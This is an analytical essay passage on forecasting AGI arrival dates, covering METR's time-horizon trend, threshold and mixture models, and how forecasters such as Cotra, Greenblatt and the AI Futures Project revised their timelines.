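From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon grew 180-fold in 35 months, which is about 7.5 doublings, or one every 4.7 months. METR originally estimated a doubling every 7 months for 2019 to 2025. In January 2026 it replaced its tasks with a longer suite, Time Horizon 1.1. On that suite, the doubling time was 131 days measured from 2023 and 89 days measured from 2024. METR (2026) warned that the trend is somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks.

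The forum post *METR Time Horizons* put the recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicted slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of compute spending and could no longer grow faster than the rest. Ryan Greenblatt used the same measure in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025).

The 50% level is a convention, chosen because it is the easiest to estimate. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed how to convert it. He found that METR's results fit a simple rule in which an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a human would need for the task. If T is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length L is then

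2^(−L/T),

so doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a one-day horizon has a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work but only a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The rule puts the 80% horizon at 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon at about one seventieth. METR's measurement for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about a quarter. Ord called the fit suggestive and did not claim that it holds outside METR's tasks.

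In a threshold model, a stricter reliability standard adds a fixed number of doublings to the distance. Requiring 80% success adds 1.6 doublings, and requiring 99% adds 6.1. At one doubling every four months, the 99% standard adds a delay of about two years.

Some doublings may be harder than others, however. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Frontier models crossed this easy stretch between GPT-4 and o1, so a trend fitted through 2023 and 2024 probably overstates the pace of progress. The pace since o1 is a better guide, because Fithian's curve is close to a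 straight line outside that stretch.

### The ceiling of 2026

METR can bracket a model's ability only if the model solves some tasks and fails others. By early 2026 it was running out of tasks that models failed. Most of its original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). The new suite had 31 tasks of more than eight hours, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest.

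The 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are 3.6 doublings apart, which is more than a year of progress at the recent pace. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, described the benchmark as nearly saturated. In January she had forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours, but by March she thought this was much too conservative. In May METR could give only a lower bound of 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, and it said its existing tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons.

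METR published an update in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that capabilities were also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises the changes. METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but models did worse where success depends on judgement. For example, METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful.

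### A worked threshold

Suppose, for illustration, that the horizon is now 12 hours and that a forecaster's estimate of the horizon sufficient for AGI is centred on 2,048 hours, about a year of full-time work. The estimate is normally distributed in doublings with a standard deviation of three, so the forecaster is about two-thirds sure that the threshold lies between 256 and 16,384 hours.

The centre is 7.4 doublings away. With a doubling every four months, the horizon grows by three doublings a year and gets there in about two and a half years. At the start, the threshold's density is 0.0063 per doubling and the chance that it is still ahead is 99.3%, so the hazard runs at

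0.0063 × 3 / 0.993 = 1.9% a year.

A year later it runs at 15%. The table gives the chance of AGI in each whole year, if it has not arrived before.

| Assumptions | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Within three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 4 months | 6% | 27% | 56% | 70% |
| Doubling every 7 months | 2% | 7% | 15% | 22% |
| Every 4 months, standard deviation of six doublings | 14% | 23% | 33% | 56% |
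| Every 4 months, 20% chance that no horizon is enough | 5% | 21% | 41% | 56% |

The doubling time matters more than anything else in the table, yet METR's own estimates for different periods range from three months to seven.

Greater uncertainty about the threshold more than doubles the hazard in the first year, because it puts more probability on thresholds just above the current level. Someone who thinks the required horizon could be almost anything should therefore think AGI is more likely next year, but less likely within three years, than someone who is fairly sure the required horizon is about 2,000 hours.

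The last row covers the possibility that no horizon is enough, because AGI needs something the tasks do not test. Its probability works like the weight Davidson gave to AGI being impossible, and rises from 20% to 45% after three years without AGI.

Twelve hours is probably too low a starting point for the end of 2026, since newer models have longer time horizons. Each doubling already achieved beyond twelve hours brings the schedule forward by one doubling time.

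### Mixing the trend with a constant rate

A forecaster who doesn't trust the threshold model enough to use it alone can, for example, give it half the weight and give the other half to the calendar-year prior. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, that prior puts the chance of AGI at about 0.27% a year after 70 years of failure. The two models must have the same target, so a threshold for automating programmers cannot be mixed with a prior for AGI.

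The weights then change by Bayes' rule, as they did for the clocks. With a doubling every four months, the threshold model gives three years without AGI a probability of 30%. The constant-rate prior gives it 99%. After three such years, the weight on the threshold model is

0.30 / (0.30 + 0.99) = 23%.

| Year | Weight on the threshold model at the start of the year | Chance of AGI in the year |
|---|---|---|
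| 1 | 50% | 3% |
| 2 | 48% | 13% |
| 3 | 41% | 23% |
| 4 | 23% | 19% |
| 5 | 6% | 6% |
| 6 | 0.6% | 0.8% |

The combined hazard rises while the threshold model's own hazard is climbing, then collapses as that model loses its weight.

Non-arrival was strong evidence against the threshold model because the model had put 70% of its probability on arrival within those three years, which gave a ratio of 0.30 against it. Davidson's calendar and compute clocks spread their probability over centuries, so 64 years of failure shifted the odds between them by a ratio of only 0.74. If the threshold model had assumed a doubling every seven months, it would have put much less probability on those three years, and non-arrival would have cut its weight only to 44%.

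This test assumes that the horizon kept doubling on schedule. If it grew more slowly, the threshold may take longer to reach, and the evidence against the model is weaker. If it did grow on schedule, the most probable explanation within the model is that the threshold is higher, and its median rises from about 2,000 hours to about 18,000 after three years without AGI. A forecaster who adopts the higher threshold should also adopt the lower weight on the model, because keeping the weight at 50% ignores the evidence against it.

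The mixture's median date for AGI is just under five years away at the start, but about 200 years away after three years without AGI. No sensible forecaster would change their estimate that much. The jump happens because one model in the mixture puts AGI within a few years and another puts it centuries away, with nothing in between. Adding models with slower trends or wider thresholds would fill the gap.

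Real forecasts have a milder form of the same problem. A reader of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, asked whether another year of data should make its forecast more precise. One of its authors replied that on average it should, but that if the forecast moved later, the group might become less confident because the probability would spread over more years.

### From a horizon to an automated coder

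The best-known model of this kind is the AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project published in December 2025. It forecasts when an automated coder will arrive, a milestone the group defines as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This milestone is narrower than AGI, for which the group uses "top-expert-dominating AI", meaning AI that matches or beats the best human specialists in nearly every kind of cognitive work.

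The original version first projected effective compute, which combines growth in training compute with better algorithms. The projection included the speed-up from AI systems that help with research. The model then related METR's horizon to effective compute. The forecaster chose the horizon that an automated coder would need, and the model converted it into an amount of effective compute and a date.

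Users of the model can also choose whether to assume that each doubling takes less effort than the last, which the group calls superexponential growth. The argument is that a system able to do a year's work may need little further improvement to do two years' work. Under superexponential growth, the horizon can become very long quickly, so the number of doublings left before the threshold matters less.

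Daniel Kokotajlo's December median was late 2029, and Eli Lifland's was early 2032. The group's earlier model, built for its scenario *AI 2027*, had given December 2028 for a similar but somewhat stronger milestone, and Lifland's median for that milestone had been 2030. The new model therefore moved the dates later. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved them earlier again.

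| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time of the horizon | 5.5 months to 4 | 5.5 months to 4.5 |
| Required 80% horizon | 3 years to 1 year | no change given |
| Median date for an automated coder | late 2029 to mid-2028 | early 2032 to mid-2030 |

The group revised the doubling time because METR's new suite showed a faster trend, new models had kept to it, and the group had reanalysed the older data. Kokotajlo cut his required horizon because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The post does not say how much of his shift came from each change, but Lifland's forecast moved about as far with no change to the threshold. This suggests that the data accounted for most of Kokotajlo's shift.

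A simplified calculation gives a similar result. Suppose, for illustration, that the 80% horizon was 3 hours in early 2026, a quarter of the 12-hour figure, and that growth is purely exponential. Reaching three years of work, or 6,000 hours, then takes 11 doublings, which is 60 months at the old pace and 44 at the new one. Lowering the threshold to 2,000 hours shortens the 44 months to 38. The faster trend accounts for 16 of the 22 months saved and the lower threshold for 6. If the threshold changes first, the trend accounts for 14 months and the threshold for 9, with the total rounding to 23. In either order, the faster trend explains between three-fifths and three-quarters of the shift.

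The lower threshold is harder to defend than the faster trend. Claude Opus 4.6 had already raised the measured horizon and helped to shorten the doubling time. Cutting the required horizon because the same model was impressive counts the same evidence twice, unless the model was impressive in ways that METR's tasks had missed. That is possible, since coding agents had become much more useful in practice over the same months, but the forecaster would have to separate any such gains from those the measured horizon already reflects.

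### Replacing the threshold

By August the group had lost some confidence in the horizon threshold. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that it was unclear which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. They also noted that people disagree strongly about how superexponential the trend is, and that the answer can change the forecast enormously.

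They added two other quantities with their own thresholds, the revenue of the leading AI developer and coding uplift, which is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They preferred uplift, which has a clearer threshold because an automated coder must by definition make human engineers dispensable.

In the simplest version, uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put present uplift at 2, the doubling time of uplift minus one at five months, and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. Uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder arrives in May 2028.

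This makes the threshold clearer but the measurement worse. A METR study had found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. A survey of Anthropic's staff had found an uplift of 4. If present uplift were 1.2 instead of 2, the same calculation would put the threshold 33 months away, in 2029.

The AI Futures Project ran each method separately and averaged the forecasts, using weights each author chose. All three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo took this as a reason for slightly more confidence. It is a weak reason, because he had chosen the inputs to all three. The authors tried not to look at the results while choosing, but admitted they might have been biased towards their existing views.

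| Automated coder, August 2026 | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three forecasters had the same data and almost agreed on the earliest dates, but they disagreed about how long an automated coder might take if the simple trend failed. Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance that no automated coder would exist in April 2030, and Lifland gave nearly 50%. If none exists then, the evidence would favour Lifland's forecast by about five to one.

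But all three forecasts assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible. If companies or governments deliberately slow it down, AGI's absence is much weaker evidence about which forecast was right.

### Filtering on an unexpected speed-up

In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provided new evidence from outside the model. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that METR estimated benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration, as of October 2026, to AI.

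Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, translated this into progress 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. Even their most aggressive August forecast had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. They reran the existing model and kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. This is Bayes' rule with a likelihood of 1 for futures that fit and 0 for the rest.

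The milestone in this update is a superhuman AI researcher, reached roughly when a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI. Kokotajlo had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The filtered model put the median in February 2027. The date was later when the futures also had to match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, because the acceleration then had to be more gradual than in most of the futures that passed the first filter. Other methods, mostly simple extrapolations, gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. The authors all now expected the milestone in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development.

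Filtering shows what the model implies if the model is correct and the observation is accurate. It does not assess whether the observation's 4% chance under the model is a reason to doubt the model. Suppose a forecaster gave 90% to the model and 10% to a rival that had given this observation a 40% chance. The observation would raise the rival's weight to 53%, and the forecast would then depend more on the rival's predictions than on the model's. Lifland and colleagues looked for reasons the model had been wrong but reached no strong conclusions.

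The observation is also uncertain. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations. METR was confident that faster scaling of training compute had not caused the acceleration. But the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it, and they did not settle how much AI contributed. If the inputs explain it, the speed-up may last only as long as the spending keeps accelerating. If AI explains it, better AI should speed up research further. A likelihood of 0 or 1 is too confident for this evidence. One that favours futures near 1.7 without excluding the others would give a more moderate forecast.

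### Benchmark tasks and real work

The most common objection to these forecasts is that METR's tasks are easier for AI than ordinary work. METR itself notes that a computer can score every task in the original suite automatically, few tasks punish mistakes, and none involves working with other agents. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer, rather than someone who already knows the project, could do in two hours. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that the human times come from a very small and biased sample, and concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers.

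Witkin's conclusion is too strong for a forecaster interested in the trend, because a constant error in the human times would shift the horizon without changing its growth rate. If every human time in the suite were twice as long as it should be, the horizon would be off by one doubling and the forecast by about four months.

Differences between kinds of task are more serious. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026 AI systems would have a 50% horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. At 90% reliability, it predicted a horizon of hours or days on the same kind of task. Any single figure for the horizon depends on the mix of tasks, and so does the threshold, so a forecaster who takes a threshold from one kind of work and a trend from another has no reason to expect AGI when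 the trend reaches the threshold.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam tried to measure the gap using data that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. On real internal tasks, AI systems succeeded 80% of the time when the tasks were about 9 minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI, after he adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmarks were 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI.

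A 33-fold gap is five doublings, so if it stayed constant, it would delay the crossing by about 20 months at the recent pace. A forecaster who had already set a high threshold to allow for messy work should not adjust for the gap again. Kokotajlo's required horizon of a year or more probably includes some such allowance, since few individual coding tasks take that long.

Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicted. A widening gap matters more than the gap's size because it would lower x′(t) as well as x(t). In the worked example, slowing the doubling time from four months to seven cut the chance of AGI within three years from 70% to 22%. But four months is a short record, and researchers may give AI systems harder work as the systems improve, which would hold down the measured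 success rate. To tell these explanations apart, the companies would have to publish success rates on a fixed set of real tasks over time.

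## Two forecasters who revised their dates: Cotra in 2022 and Greenblatt in 2025

Most people who revise a forecast after seeing progress reconsider and publish new probabilities without ever writing down a likelihood. Ajeya Cotra in 2022 and Ryan Greenblatt in 2025 gave figures from before and after their revisions, along with their reasons, so a reader can infer the likelihoods these imply. Cotra moved her dates earlier, while Greenblatt moved his later even though AI was improving faster than its historical trend that year.

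### Cotra's forecast from biology

In September 2020, Cotra published a draft report forecasting transformative AI, which she defined in the 2021 podcast episode *Forecasting Transformative AI* as software that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. She estimated the compute needed to train such a system from biological comparisons. One used the computation in a human brain, and another used all the computation in animal brains over evolutionary history. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on the forecast, the evolutionary figure was about 10^45 operations, while GPT-3 took about 10^23. Cotra averaged several such estimates and used trends in spending, hardware prices and algorithms to project when somebody could afford the training run. Her median was about 2050,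 with a 15% chance by 2036.

In 2022 Cotra raised the chance by 2036 from 15% to 35% and the chance by 2050 from 50% to 60%, and moved her median to about 2040. She described the change as a likelihood ratio of about 3 for 2036 and about 1.5 for 2050. Both figures are right, since the odds rose from 15/85 (0.176) to 35/65 (0.538) for 2036, a factor of 3.05, and from 1 to 60/40 for 2050, a factor of 1.5.

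The two ratios are also consistent with each other, because they compare different groups of dates. The table's last column shows how much she scaled each period's probability up or down.

| Transformative AI arrives | 2020 | 2022 | New probability divided by old |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2036 | 15% | 35% | 2.33 |
| 2036 to 2050 | 35% | 25% | 0.71 |
| After 2050, or never | 50% | 40% | 0.80 |

If the whole revision were a Bayesian update, the last column would be proportional to the likelihood of everything Cotra had learned. That evidence would then be slightly less probable if transformative AI arrives between 2036 and 2050 than if it arrives later. This is odd, because most signs of fast progress should be more probable the sooner transformative AI comes. Cotra expected her numbers to be volatile, so the difference may mean nothing. But she also explained that if most of her models were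 wrong, she would fall back on simple priors, and her probability would rise very slowly towards 75%. Such priors would keep some probability on late dates whatever she learned about compute.

### Why Cotra changed her mind

The table lists Cotra's reasons for earlier dates roughly in her order of importance, followed by two reasons for later dates. She thought the reasons for earlier dates were much stronger overall.

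| Reason | Direction | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Automating most AI research would be enough to count | Earlier | Changed definition |
| The first transformative systems need not learn new skills efficiently | Earlier | Second thoughts, following from the new definition |
| Scaling language models up to roughly brain size might be enough | Earlier | Second thoughts |
| Useful AI attracts investment and speeds up research | Earlier | Second thoughts |
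| Deep learning kept improving with scale | Earlier | New evidence |
| Some benchmark scores rose faster than forecasters had predicted | Earlier | New evidence |
| Compute in 2020 was nearly ten times cheaper than she had assumed | Earlier | Corrected input |
| Large models need more training data than she had assumed | Later | New evidence |
| Companies had found few valuable uses for language models | Later | New evidence |

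In 2020 Cotra pictured a system that could do almost everything a remote worker can do, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought that automating most of the work in machine learning would be enough, because AI systems that sped up AI research would soon produce the other capabilities. In her simplified example, people would need ten more years to build an AI scientist, but only one if they suddenly had AI developers that made the field ten times faster.

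This also removed a compute-intensive requirement. Cotra had thought that a transformative system would need to learn unfamiliar skills quickly, and that training it to do so would mean giving it many long learning tasks. By 2022 she had come to think that a system good at coding could transform AI research without this ability, though she had seen little evidence that the training had come to need less compute.

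The new evidence had a smaller effect on Cotra's forecast because her 2020 model already gave an 80% chance that scaling up existing techniques would work. Two more years of successful scaling raised her confidence only modestly. She called the fast benchmark gains "some update" and was unsure how large the update should be.

The result about training data shows how much a likelihood can depend on the forecaster's model. Research published in 2022, known as Chinchilla, found that training data should grow in proportion to the size of a model, not more slowly, as Cotra had assumed. She had fixed the size by comparison with the brain, so for her the result made training more expensive. A commenter objected that a better way of scaling must bring AGI closer, since developers could still use the old one. Another commenter explained that both could be right, because the finding raises the cost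 of training a model of a given size but lowers the cost of reaching a given level of performance.

### A dip in the hazard

Cotra also gave a 10% chance by 2026 and 15% by 2030. A list of cumulative probabilities like this can hide strange assumptions about individual years, and converting it to yearly hazards brings them out. If F is the probability at the start of a period, G the probability at the end and n the number of years between them, the average yearly hazard is

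1 − [(1 − G)/(1 − F)]^(1/n).

Counting from 2022, her figures give the following.

| Period | Probability by the end | Average yearly hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–2026 | 10% | 2.6% |
| 2026–2030 | 15% | 1.4% |
| 2030–2036 | 35% | 4.4% |
| 2036–2040 | 50% | 6.3% |
| 2040–2050 | 60% | 2.2% |

Several commenters questioned the dip in the hazard between 2026 and 2030. A hazard can fall and rise again without breaking any rule of probability, but the forecaster needs a reason for each change. One commenter suggested that growth in compute might run out before 2026. That could explain the fall, but the tripling after 2030 would need a separate explanation.

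Another commenter proposed moving the 10% from 2026 to 2027 or 2028, which removes the dip in the hazard. With 10% by 2028, the hazard is 1.7% a year until then, 2.8% until 2030 and 4.4% afterwards. Cotra replied that her figure for 2026 looked a bit too high and that she was tempted to move it to 2027 or 2028, though she expected such intuitions to change from day to day. The dip probably arose because she had thought less carefully about 2026 than about 2030 and 2036.

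She defended the drop after 2040. She argued that spending on training was growing quickly from a low base, so each year brought a large rise in inputs and in the chance of success. If nobody had built transformative AI by the 2040s or 2050s, training runs would already cost tens of billions of dollars, and spending could not keep growing as fast. The compute clock produces this peak when growth slows. The commenter who had raised the point agreed, but noted that nobody knows when the slowdown will come, and that averaging over the possible dates would make the decline more gradual.

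### Greenblatt's expectations for 2025

Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, forecasts when AI could fully automate AI research and development, a narrower target than AGI. At the start of 2025 he put the chance of full automation at about 25% by the start of 2029 and about 50% by the start of 2033.

Greenblatt had thought there were good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, as companies scaled up reinforcement learning and got larger training runs to work well. Such progress might have produced a time horizon of eight hours on METR's tasks by August, when OpenAI released GPT-5. The time horizon would have had to double about every 68 days to reach that level from o1's 40 minutes in December 2024. GPT-5 reached about three hours. Greenblatt put the doubling time at around 135 days for 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer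 record. He also thought the acceleration might have been a one-time jump with o3, which OpenAI had released earlier that year.

After GPT-5, Greenblatt lowered his probability for the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and for the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%. His 25th percentile moved from about July 2028 to July 2030, and his median from about January 2032 to January 2034.

Progress beat the historical trend, but Greenblatt still lengthened his forecast because he had put substantial weight on a much faster pace. Suppose, for illustration, that he had considered three possible paces.

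| Pace of progress | Starting weight | Automation by start of 2029 | By start of 2033 | Likelihood of what 2025 showed | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surge | 30% | 65% | 85% | 0.1 | 9% |
| Somewhat above trend | 40% | 12% | 46% | 0.6 | 73% |
| Historical trend | 30% | 2% | 20% | 0.2 | 18% |

Averaging with the starting weights gives a 25% chance by 2029 and 50% by 2033. The new weights give 15% and 45%. The year's results lowered the weight on the historical trend, and that change alone would have brought the dates forward. But they lowered the weight on a surge by more, and most of the probability before 2029 had come from the surge.

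This also explains why his forecast for 2033 moved so little. His probability of automation before 2029 fell from 25% to 15%, while his probability for 2029 to 2033 rose from 25% to 30% and for after 2033 from 50% to 55%. The middle period gained proportionally the most. Greenblatt thought there was a reasonable case that events in 2025 should have *raised* the probability of automation by 2033, because they made him more confident that a fast trend would continue. But he did not think this outweighed the lost chance of a surge.

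Greenblatt doubted that AI research would be automated by 2029. He thought this would probably require AI systems that could complete month-long tasks 80% of the time by the start of 2028, so the length of tasks they could complete would have to double every 96 days. He gave this a 25% chance. He then expected it to take substantially more than a year to automate research engineering, and perhaps another three to eighteen months to automate the rest of AI research. Even allowing for AI speeding up these last stages, this left little time before 2029.

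A reader asked whether Greenblatt was reading too much into one release, since OpenAI might have designed GPT-5 to be cheap to run rather than as impressive as possible. That would make a modest result more likely even if progress was about to surge, so GPT-5 alone should be weaker evidence. But Greenblatt was also relying on the whole year's record, in which several larger training runs and much more reinforcement learning had produced no very large jump.

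### From late 2025 to 2026

Greenblatt expected a doubling time of about 170 days over the following two years. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, published in November 2025, he calculated that the trend would bring the horizon to 16 hours by the end of 2026. He gave Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 a 6% chance. "Powerful AI" is a more demanding milestone than automated AI research.

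Progress was faster than Greenblatt expected. At 170 days per doubling, GPT-5's three-hour time horizon would have grown to about six hours by the release of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR's estimate for that model was twice as long, though very uncertain. By May, the longest horizon had reached the 16 hours he had projected for December.

In April 2026, in the Redwood Research post on software tasks that are easy to check, Greenblatt raised his chance of full automation by the end of 2028 from about 15% back up to about 26%, close to his estimate at the start of 2025. He gave a 30% chance of "AI R&D parity" by the same date, with a median of early 2031. Parity is a slightly weaker milestone than full automation, reached when a company would lose more by going back to the AI of 2020 than by dismissing everyone who works on AI research.

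Models had beaten Greenblatt's expectations twice in a row. He had expected AI systems' time horizon on easy-to-check tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, and now thought it was about twenty times as long. In his own tests, AI systems did an estimated three to twelve months of useful work on software projects that would take people three to thirty years. On a hard AI research task, they made only a few days to a little over a week of progress. A commenter on the Redwood Research post argued that the longest software tasks look impressive mainly because they are easy to divide among many workers, but still thought that recent developments were evidence for earlier dates.

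Another reader pointed out that extending the newer trend in a straight line would bring forward the date when AI can do month-long tasks by only about six months, much less than Greenblatt had moved his median. Greenblatt replied that he now expected faster progress and more acceleration from AI itself, and that he expected the doubling time to start shortening sooner. Much of his shift therefore came from a changed view of how AI progress speeds up further progress. In the same discussion, under the AI Futures Project's spring update, he gave figures for full automation, then partly withdrew them after thinking more carefully, and said his views were not very stable.

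According to Lifland and colleagues, Greenblatt estimated in August 2026 that AI was multiplying the labour that goes into AI research by about 1.7. In a post that 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists among its sources, he also wrote that a genuine fourfold gain at Anthropic would radically shorten his timelines. His own estimate was well short of that level.

Cotra's later statements all moved in the same direction. In January 2026 she reviewed her predictions for 2025 on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, and found that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. She had forecast $17 billion a year for the leading AI companies, and the figure was about $30 billion. She then gave a 10% chance that AI research would be nearly fully automated by the end of 2026, meaning that a company could dismiss its whole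 technical staff and its progress would slow by less than a quarter. By March Cotra, who now works at METR, expected a horizon of over 100 hours by the end of the year, four times her January forecast. In spring 2026 her median for AI research parity was early 2030. In the Asterisk interview *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, she thought it more likely than not that AI systems able to sustain themselves without people would exist within ten years. The other guest, the journalist Timothy B. Lee, gave that less than a 10% chance within twenty years.

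If transformative AI does not arrive by the end of 2026 and nothing else changes, Cotra's 2022 figures imply a 28% chance that it arrives by 2036 and a median of about 2045. She now expects much faster progress, even allowing for the easier milestone in her current forecast, so the evidence since 2022 has shortened her timeline more than the continued absence of transformative AI has lengthened it.

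### Whether later progress supported the revisions

Cotra's 2022 revision was in the right direction, but it barely addressed the largest error in her 2020 model, the assumption that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year. Of the reasons she gave for the revision, only the one about investment speeding up research came close to addressing this error. Astral Codex Ten reports that algorithms became three times as efficient each year. Together with growth in hardware and spending, this made effective compute grow 10.7-fold a year, whereas Cotra and Davidson, in his later model, had expected 3.6-fold. A tenfold gain takes just under a year at the actual rate, compared with 1.8 years at the expected rate. Correcting these inputs in Davidson's model, which also allows for AI improving itself, brings AGI to about 2030.

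Greenblatt did not necessarily misread the evidence in 2025, although his revision looks worse in hindsight because the surge he had discounted partly arrived within months. If a forecaster with coherent beliefs gives an event a 15% chance, the forecast can later reach 26% in at most 15/26, or 58%, of possible futures. The event must happen in at least 26% of the futures where the forecast reaches 26%, but it happens in only 15% of all futures. A rise from 15% to 26% within a few months is therefore fairly unremarkable.

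Repeated movement in one direction is more worrying, because a forecaster who can predict that the next revision will bring the date forward should bring it forward now. Cotra's medians moved from 2050 to 2040 and then to around 2030, though for increasingly easy milestones. In 2022 she suspected that she was updating too slowly because a large change would make her earlier forecast look unreasonable. She also described pressure in the opposite direction, because most people around her believed in short timelines and hardly anyone criticised hers for being too short. Two revisions are too few to tell whether she updated too slowly or saw a run of surprising years.

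### What a ratio of three measures

Cotra calculated her likelihood ratio of 3 by dividing her new odds by her old ones. She interpreted it as showing that her "observations and logical updates from thinking more" were three times as probable if transformative AI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't. But any two probabilities give such a ratio, whatever caused the change between them. Calculated this way, the ratio measures how much the forecaster's odds changed, and it measures the evidence only if they changed for no other reason.

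Cotra had several other reasons for revising her dates. Her most important change, the lower bar for transformative AI, made the question easier. Suppose that asking the 2022 question in 2020 would have given 22% instead of 15%, or odds of 0.282. The ratio of her 2022 odds to these would be 0.538/0.282, or 1.9. Removing the effects of her second thoughts and the corrected price of compute would reduce it further. Given how little weight she put on the new evidence, a ratio well below 2 seems a fair guess for its share of the revision.

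Other forecasters therefore can't apply Cotra's ratio of 3 to their own priors. Part of it reflects a correction to the price of compute in her model, an error that a calendar-year prior never contained. So raising Davidson's 8% to 21%, as in the earlier illustration, would be wrong even if her revision were exactly right. A forecaster should use only the part of the ratio that comes from evidence, after checking that their prior doesn't already include that evidence.

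Greenblatt's revision is closer to a real likelihood because he compared what happened with something he had expected. But in August he described the eight-hour horizon only as what fast progress "might have looked like", and he reconstructed part of his start-of-year forecast afterwards. His probabilities imply a 50% chance by January 2033, but his stated median for the same period was January 2032. The illustrative likelihoods in the table above were chosen to reproduce his figures and do so almost exactly, but other combinations of weights and likelihoods would fit equally well.

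A likelihood ratio measures evidence when the forecaster estimates its two likelihoods separately. Cotra's 2020 model gave her no way to do this for benchmarks. She joked that she would have needed to know how well a mouse could code after millennia of being bred for it, and said she would have relied on other forecasters for near-term achievements. Without her own prediction, she could tell that progress had been faster than those forecasters expected, but not how much faster than her model implied.

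## Agreeing in advance what a milestone would show

Cotra could not say how surprising the benchmark gains of 2020 to 2022 were under her own model, because she had never worked out what the model implied about them. A forecaster can avoid this problem by making a conditional forecast before anyone knows whether a milestone will happen. The forecast gives one probability of AGI by some date if the milestone happens and another if it doesn't. Once the outcome is clear, the forecaster adopts the probability that applies.

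Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster gives a milestone a 40% chance of happening by the end of 2028. The forecaster would put AGI by 2036 at 35% if it happens and at 10% if it doesn't. Today's forecast must be the average of the two, weighted by their chances:

0.4 × 35% + 0.6 × 10% = 20%.

The same numbers give the likelihood ratio. The chance that the milestone and AGI by 2036 both happen is 0.4 × 35% = 14%, so the milestone happens in 14/20, or 70%, of the futures that contain AGI by 2036. It happens in 26/80, or 32.5%, of the other futures. The ratio is 0.70/0.325, or about 2.2. If the milestone doesn't happen, the ratio is 0.30/0.675, or 0.44. The forecaster doesn't have to estimate either likelihood directly, because both follow from deciding in advance what to believe if the milestone happens.

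The probabilities also constrain one another. Someone who gives AGI a 20% chance and the milestone a 40% chance can give AGI at most a 50% chance if the milestone is reached. A figure of 60% would put the overall chance of AGI at 24% or more, since 0.4 × 60% = 24%, which exceeds the original 20%.

The 35% is an average over all futures in which the milestone happens, so it reflects the other progress those futures usually contain. If the forecaster has already raised the estimate because of that progress, multiplying the odds by 2.2 when the milestone arrives would count some of the evidence twice.

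### The Olympiad bet

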